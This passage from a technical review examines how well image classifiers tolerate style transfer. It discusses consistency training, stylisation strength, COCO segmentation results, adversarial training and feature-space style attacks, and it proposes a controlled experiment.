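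This may be why the gains on Stylized-ImageNet are small. The best AdvBN network classified 19.5 per cent of it correctly, against 56.2 per cent for the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on such images. Their network had also learned to cope with the decoder's blur and artefacts, which do not arise in methods that change only feature statistics, so brushstrokes do not account for the whole gap.

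## How much invariance survives strong style transfer

Consistency training often uses mild changes, such as adding noise, blurring, recolouring, or averaging a photograph with its stylised copy. Applying a painting's style at full strength changes an image far more. A network that has become invariant to the mild changes may also be invariant to full-strength style transfer, but the consistency loss does not ensure this.

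### Why a guarantee for small changes is only local

A consistency loss reduces feature movement only for changes of the size and kind that the training procedure generates, and leaves larger changes unconstrained.

Take a hypothetical photograph of a cat for which the score for "cat" exceeds the score for "dog" by 2. This difference is the margin, m. Since each score is a weighted sum of features, there is a limit to how much the margin can change when the features move by a distance d. Call this limit L per unit of movement, and let it be 1.5 here. The answer cannot change from "cat" to "dog" as long as

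$$L\,d < m, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad d < \frac{2}{1.5} \approx 1.33$$

| Change to the image | Feature movement | Largest change in margin | Possible margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| Full stylisation | 3 | 4.5 | −2.5 to 6.5 |

Blur cannot change the answer, because the margin stays positive even in the worst case, but stylisation could. The answer changes if the features move more than 1.33 in the direction that favours "dog" over "cat". Movement perpendicular to that direction does not affect the margin. In a layer of 2,048 features, a movement of 3 in a random direction would typically shift the features by only about 0.07 along the dog-cat direction. Style transfer may shift them further, because it adds patterns that the network's channels detect, and some of these patterns are evidence for other classes.

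Suppose consistency training reduces how far blur moves the features from 0.4 to 0.1. If all other movements shrank by the same factor, stylisation would move the features by 0.75, which is within the safe distance. But the network may have learned to cancel blur specifically, which would do little against brushstrokes.

Training with weak stylisation is closer to the test, because it at least samples the right kind of change. In the encoder of the AdaIN network, the movement is exactly proportional to the stylisation strength:

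$$\big[(1-\alpha) f(c) + \alpha\,\mathrm{AdaIN}(f(c), f(s))\big] - f(c) = \alpha\,\big[\mathrm{AdaIN}(f(c), f(s)) - f(c)\big]$$

Full stylisation therefore moves these features in the same direction as a strength of 0.1, but ten times as far. The decoder and the classifier are nonlinear, so the classifier's own features may not move proportionally. A classifier trained at strengths up to 0.3 could give a stable prediction up to that strength and a different one soon after.

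Even at the trained strength, a low loss doesn't guarantee a small movement for every image, because the loss is an average. An average movement of 0.4 could mean 0.2 for nine images in ten and 2.2 for the tenth, which is beyond the safe distance. A smaller movement is also no safer if the margin shrinks in proportion. For example, a network that halves all its features and keeps the same final layer halves both the movement and the margin.

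### Testing at every strength

In *Trapped in texture bias?*, Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) measured how performance changes as style transfer becomes stronger. They tested 68 existing models for instance segmentation, the task of finding each object in a picture, naming its class and marking its pixels. They used the validation images of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and did not train any of the models on stylised images.

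One study stylised images with AdaIN at strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. As a control, it blended each original photograph with its stylised copy, pixel by pixel. The control sequence starts from the untouched photograph and preserves the original textures and shapes over more of the range. Comparing the two sequences helps separate the effect of a new texture from the effect of the damage AdaIN does to an image.

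The score is average precision, which measures how well a model finds, names and outlines objects. Theodoridis and colleagues divide it by the same model's score on the original photographs, so 100 per cent means no loss. On fully stylised images, the models kept 18 per cent of their performance on average. Even at α = 0, where only the decoder alters the photograph, they kept only 58 per cent. Shu and colleagues found a similar loss in a classifier.

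Performance stayed fairly constant between α = 0 and α = 0.3, then declined. By α = 0.3, the colours had already changed almost as much as at full strength, so colour is probably not the main cause of the later decline. An experiment that stopped at 0.3 would have made these models look tolerant of new styles.

All the model families became less accurate as stylisation grew stronger, but their ranking stayed much the same. Mild tests can therefore help to compare models, though they do not predict how accurate those models will be on strongly stylised images.

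### Lost texture and lost boundaries

Strong stylisation can erase an object's outline as well as replace its texture. To separate these effects, Theodoridis and colleagues used COCO's hand-drawn object masks to stylise only the objects or only the background. Either way, the outline remains visible where the stylised and original areas meet. The table shows the average percentage of performance that the models kept.

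| Stylised area | Objects counted | α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | All | 58 | 18 |
| Whole image | Small | 19 | 4 |
| Whole image | Large | 78 | 28 |
| Objects only | All | 72 | 47 |
| Objects only | Large | 87 | 56 |
| Background only | Small | 63 | 63 |
| Background only | Large | 96 | 101 |

For large objects, performance at full strength rose from 28 to 56 per cent when the stylisation was kept inside the object's outline. The untouched background probably contributed little to this gain, because stylising only the background hardly affected performance on large objects. Much of the loss from full stylisation therefore seems to come from lost boundaries. Performance still fell from 87 to 56 per cent with outlines intact, which shows that a new texture also reduces performance by itself, although strong stylisation can erase contours inside an object too.

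Performance on small objects falls by four fifths before any style is added, so tests on them provide little information about the effect of style. Small objects make up 41 per cent of the objects in COCO, which explains much of the low average at α = 0.

Stylising only the objects also alters less of the image, which might explain the better scores. Theodoridis and colleagues tested this explanation with random black and white pixels and rejected it. However, the masks add an artificial cue, because a stylised dog on an unstylised lawn has an unusually clear edge.

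Some of the models started from networks pre-trained with MoCo, PIRL and similar methods, which train a network to give altered copies of a photograph similar features and are the closest the comparison comes to consistency training. These models were about as robust as those pre-trained with labels. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that the later training on segmentation hid any difference, so such pre-training may still help against new styles. Deeper networks and some model designs were more robust, but two designs that model object boundaries explicitly, BMask and BCNet, had no advantage.

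### Whether the label is still valid

A low score at α = 1 may mean that a model relies on texture, or that the object is no longer recognisable. Theodoridis and colleagues looked through their images and found that style transfer from some paintings had completely dissolved the objects. They did not test people, so their scores do not show how much of the loss a better model could have avoided.

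The same problem affects classification. According to *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022), the images in Stylized-ImageNet range from highly recognisable to extremely abstract, and the best classifier in the study scored a little over 55 per cent on them. That score would be close to the human level if people could recognise 60 per cent of the images, but far below it if they could recognise 95 per cent.

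Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, warn that researchers cannot assume that people classify altered images almost perfectly. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including some from Stylized-ImageNet. The best networks were at least as accurate as people on most of the sets, and the largest improvements came from training on far more images.

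Other kinds of alteration lower human accuracy too. *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020) tested people and three convolutional networks on objects with altered shapes and colours. People had a median accuracy of 73.8 per cent, while the networks scored between 46 and 52 per cent. People also misnamed some of the shapes in the cue-conflict images of Kim and colleagues. Networks should therefore not be expected to score perfectly on strongly altered images.

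Mussard and colleagues dealt with the problem when they built their stylised datasets. They acknowledge that stylisation can make the main object unrecognisable to people, but considered checking every image by hand too tedious. They filtered the styles automatically and then measured the fidelity of each one:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{accuracy on stylised images}_i}{\text{accuracy on original images}_i}$$

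Fidelity, computed over N experiments, is a simple classifier's accuracy on the stylised images divided by its accuracy on the originals. The classifier uses the features of an EfficientNet. If it classifies 90 per cent of the originals and 72 per cent of the stylised images correctly, fidelity is 0.8. All 20 retained styles scored above 0.8.

High fidelity shows that a network can still identify the class, but people may not be able to. A network may use faint patterns that people overlook, or fail to use an outline that people recognise at once. Choosing styles by a network's accuracy also removes the styles on which networks make the most errors, so a benchmark built this way may underestimate how much style changes reduce accuracy.

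Invalid labels also matter in training. If a stylised picture retains nothing of the dog in the original photograph, a loss that matches the features of the two images can only train the network to associate that painting with dogs or to make its features less specific.

### From tiny pixel changes to new styles

Adversarial training makes networks resist very small changes to pixels, so it is a useful test of whether this local stability extends to larger changes. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) adversarially trained ResNet-18s on Caltech-256 (257 object categories) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). They then tested the networks on copies of the images stylised with AdaIN, a method they had not used in training.

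The limit in the table is the largest change the training attack could make to a pixel value, presumably on the usual 0–255 scale. Accuracy under attack is measured against small pixel changes. Accuracy on stylised images is measured only on those whose originals the network classified correctly. All other figures are percentages.

| Training | Caltech-256, under attack | Caltech-256, stylised | Tiny ImageNet, under attack | Tiny ImageNet, stylised |
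|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | 16.8 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| Standard, stopped early | 0.0 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 7.2 |
| Adversarial, limit 1 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 0.2 | 18.3 |
| Adversarial, limit 2 | 7.5 | 21.9 | 1.7 | 19.3 |
| Adversarial, limit 4 | 20.1 | 21.1 | 6.9 | 20.5 |
| Adversarial, limit 8 | 31.2 | 19.8 | 14.3 | 18.8 |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on stylised images, so training on tiny changes can help with a much larger and very different change. Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on ordinary photographs, and the underfitted network, labelled "stopped early", is a control for this. It did no better than the standard network, so lower accuracy on photographs alone does not explain the gain.

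Making the classifiers more robust to attack did not further improve their accuracy on stylised images. On Caltech-256, raising the limit on pixel changes in adversarial training from 1 to 8 increased accuracy under attack from 1.7 to 31.2 per cent, while accuracy on stylised images fell slightly. This suggests that protection against pixel changes does not simply extend to new styles. Zhang and Zhu attribute the gain that adversarial training does bring on stylised images to greater reliance on shape, which even the weakest adversarial training may produce.

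Counting only images with correctly classified originals also makes the gain look larger than it is. Multiplying each network's score by its accuracy on ordinary images gives the share of all test images that it classified correctly both before and after stylisation. On Caltech-256, this share is 14.0 per cent for the standard network, 17.5 for the network with a limit of 1 and 13.1 for the network with a limit of 8. On Tiny ImageNet, the gain remains clear, with the share rising from 5.2 per cent for the standard network to 10.2 for the network with a limit of 8.

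Strong adversarial training can make other large changes more harmful. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested five ResNet-50s with different degrees of adversarial training. Those with stronger training had a higher shape bias but did worse on randomly damaged images, and rotating images by 90 degrees lowered accuracy by 50 per cent.

### Similarity between training and test changes

Robustness may depend less on the size of a change than on whether the network has trained on something similar. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested this for common corruptions. They described each alteration t by its average effect on the last hidden layer of an ordinary network:

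$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

Here x is an image and f̂ gives its features. To compare a training method with a corruption, they sampled many of the method's alterations and took the one closest to the corruption's average effect:

$$d = \min_{a} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\rVert$$

where a runs over the sampled training alterations and c over examples of the corruption. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 512 subsets of nine simple image operations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error rate. Brightness was an exception.

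It is important to use the closest alteration instead of the average. When Mintun and colleagues mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. A few strongly stylised images might likewise be enough for a network to tolerate full-strength stylisation, though the experiment did not include styles.

They then built a new test set from ten corruptions that differ from those in ImageNet-C, such as sparkles and checkerboards. They set the severity so that a standard ResNet-50 made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. The table shows error rates in per cent and how much of each method's improvement over standard training remained.

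| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65 |
| Stylised images and photographs | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian score equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix, which combines many operations, keeps far more of its improvement on a new set of unfamiliar corruptions. The new corruptions are not simply harder, because several networks whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation showed no consistent decline on them. Training on stylised images lost two thirds of its benefit on the new set. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this training helps mostly with corruptions of fine detail, which are rarer there.

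Their CIFAR-10 results may also be evidence about output consistency. AugMix had an error rate of 11.1 per cent on the standard corruptions, which matches Hendrycks and colleagues' result with the consistency loss, so the training probably included it. On dissimilar corruptions, AugMix's error rose to 16.0 per cent while standard training stayed at 27, so AugMix kept about 70 per cent of its improvement over standard training. This suggests that the benefit of consistency training extends partly to unfamiliar changes of similar severity. The results do not show how much the consistency loss contributed, because they include no network trained on the same images without it.

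Training on stylised images should bring the changes seen in training closer to those in the test. Moreno-Vera, Medina and Poco (2023), in *WSAM*, trained networks with about 80,000 styles on STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained at a style strength of 0.3 and tested robustness at 0.5, where 0 is no style and 1 is full style, using 100 test images and 20,000 random styles. Their own coefficient α runs the opposite way to AdaIN's, so α = 1 means no style.

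The WideResNet-101's accuracy stayed high when its training included stylised images, but fell sharply under some styles when it did not. The test stylisation was only modestly stronger than that used in training, and 100 images give only a rough estimate. Training and testing also used the same style-transfer method, so the network may have learned to handle the marks it leaves. On ordinary STL-10 photographs, adding stylised images to the usual augmentation raised accuracy from 88.2 to 94.7 per cent. The networks trained with ordinary labels and no consistency term, so the results show the effect of the stylised images alone.

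### Worst-case styles

A network can have high average accuracy on images restyled with random paintings and still fail on a few styles. In *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2021) looked for such styles by using optimisation to find changes in an image's feature statistics that cause an error. A decoder turned the changed features into a picture. The search resembles AdvBN's, but it produces an image that can be given to any classifier.

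The attack was tested on networks with defences against small pixel changes, using SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column gives the attack's success rate, calculated as the share of correct answers lost. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network chooses a particular wrong class, which is harder to achieve.

| Defence | Dataset | No attack | Pixel attack | Style attack | Success rate of style attack |
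|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaption | SVHN | 84.8 | 52.8 | 2.6 | 97 |
| Madry | CIFAR-10 | 77.8 | 41.4 | 7.1 | 91 |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 54.0 | 8.6 | 90 |
| Pixel-DP | CIFAR-10 | 44.3 | 30.7 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Denoise, targeted attack | ImageNet | 61.3 | 42.6 | 11.4 | 81 |
| Denoise, untargeted attack | ImageNet | 61.3 | 12.5 | 1.3 | 98 |

Passing pictures through the decoder without changing their style barely affected accuracy, so decoder damage does not explain these losses. Pixel-DP can certify that no pixel change below a certain size will alter an answer, but the style attack changes pixels by much more than that, so its guarantee does not cover the attack.

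The altered images were still recognisable. In one study, 110 participants saw each original next to its altered version for three seconds and chose the more realistic picture. They picked the altered one 41.9 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean they could not tell the difference. When the attack could change each channel's mean and spread by a factor of up to 1.25, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 78 to 14 per cent, yet people still chose the altered version 46 per cent of the time. Looking realistic is not quite the same as being easy to classify, but these changes preserve the objects in an image far better than strong style transfer from a painting does.

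Xu and colleagues found that a style attack moved a network's features about as far as a pixel attack did, although it changed the pixels much more. Pixel distance is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a style change is. The direction in which the features move also matters, and random sampling in training may rarely produce the worst direction.

In a preliminary experiment, training networks on the style attack reduced its success rate by 27 per cent and that of a colour attack by 13 per cent, but did not help against pixel attacks. Training on pixel attacks did not help against the style or colour attack. Training against one kind of change thus protected mainly against that kind and similar ones, in line with the results of Mintun and colleagues.

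### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train a convolutional network with feature consistency, then measure its accuracy at several stylisation strengths and with a style-transfer method not used in training. No such test appears to have been published, so the evidence on how far feature consistency extends is indirect. Kapoor and colleagues tested their FMA loss only on the distortions used in training. Theodoridis and colleagues varied stylisation strength but compared existing models.

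The cue-conflict test of Geirhos and colleagues comes closest to using an unseen style-transfer method, because its images were not made with AdaIN. But their networks were trained without a consistency loss, and the test measures shape bias rather than accuracy.

If a network was trained on Stylized-ImageNet, its score on the validation images does not measure how well it handles new styles. Geirhos and colleagues used the same pool of paintings to stylize the training and validation images. There are about 16 training images for every painting, so the network has probably already seen the style of nearly every validation image.

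The missing experiment would need these controls:

1. **Equal training.** Four networks with the same architecture, starting weights and number of updates would train on photographs alone, on photographs and stylised copies with ordinary labels, on the same copies with output consistency, and on the same copies with feature consistency. Researchers would tune each loss weight separately and repeat every run.
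2. **Two ranges of strength.** One set of networks would train at strengths up to 0.3 and another at strengths up to 1. This would show whether feature consistency extends beyond its training range or only helps within it.
3. **Separate styles and methods.** The test would use new paintings with AdaIN, then an optimisation-based or patch-based method. A lead that disappears with the new method would suggest that the network had learned AdaIN's artefacts.
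4. **Damage without style.** Decoded photographs at α = 0 and pixel blends would show how much of the loss comes from image processing. Stylising only the objects would help to separate lost texture from lost outlines.
5. **Feature movement and margins.** At every strength, researchers would measure how far each image's features move and how large its margin was beforehand. If feature movement stays small up to 0.3 and then rises steeply, the learned invariance is local.
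6. **A human baseline.** People would classify the same test images at every strength.

The human baseline requires a choice of viewing time. The study by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues showed images for a fifth of a second to make people's rapid recognition comparable to a network's single pass. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses that study's images and human answers, but the stylised images have only one strength of stylisation. People need more time to show whether an object remains recognisable at all, so the protocol of *LAION-C* (2025) would suit this purpose better. That study showed distorted images to 19 people for 2.5 seconds each, gave them another 2 seconds to choose one of 16 classes, and paid a bonus for good performance.

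Researchers could report each network's accuracy separately on the stylised images that most people still recognise. A network that fails on those images lacks an invariance that people have. Failure on the other images is only weak evidence of a missing invariance, because the style transfer may have removed the object along with its texture.
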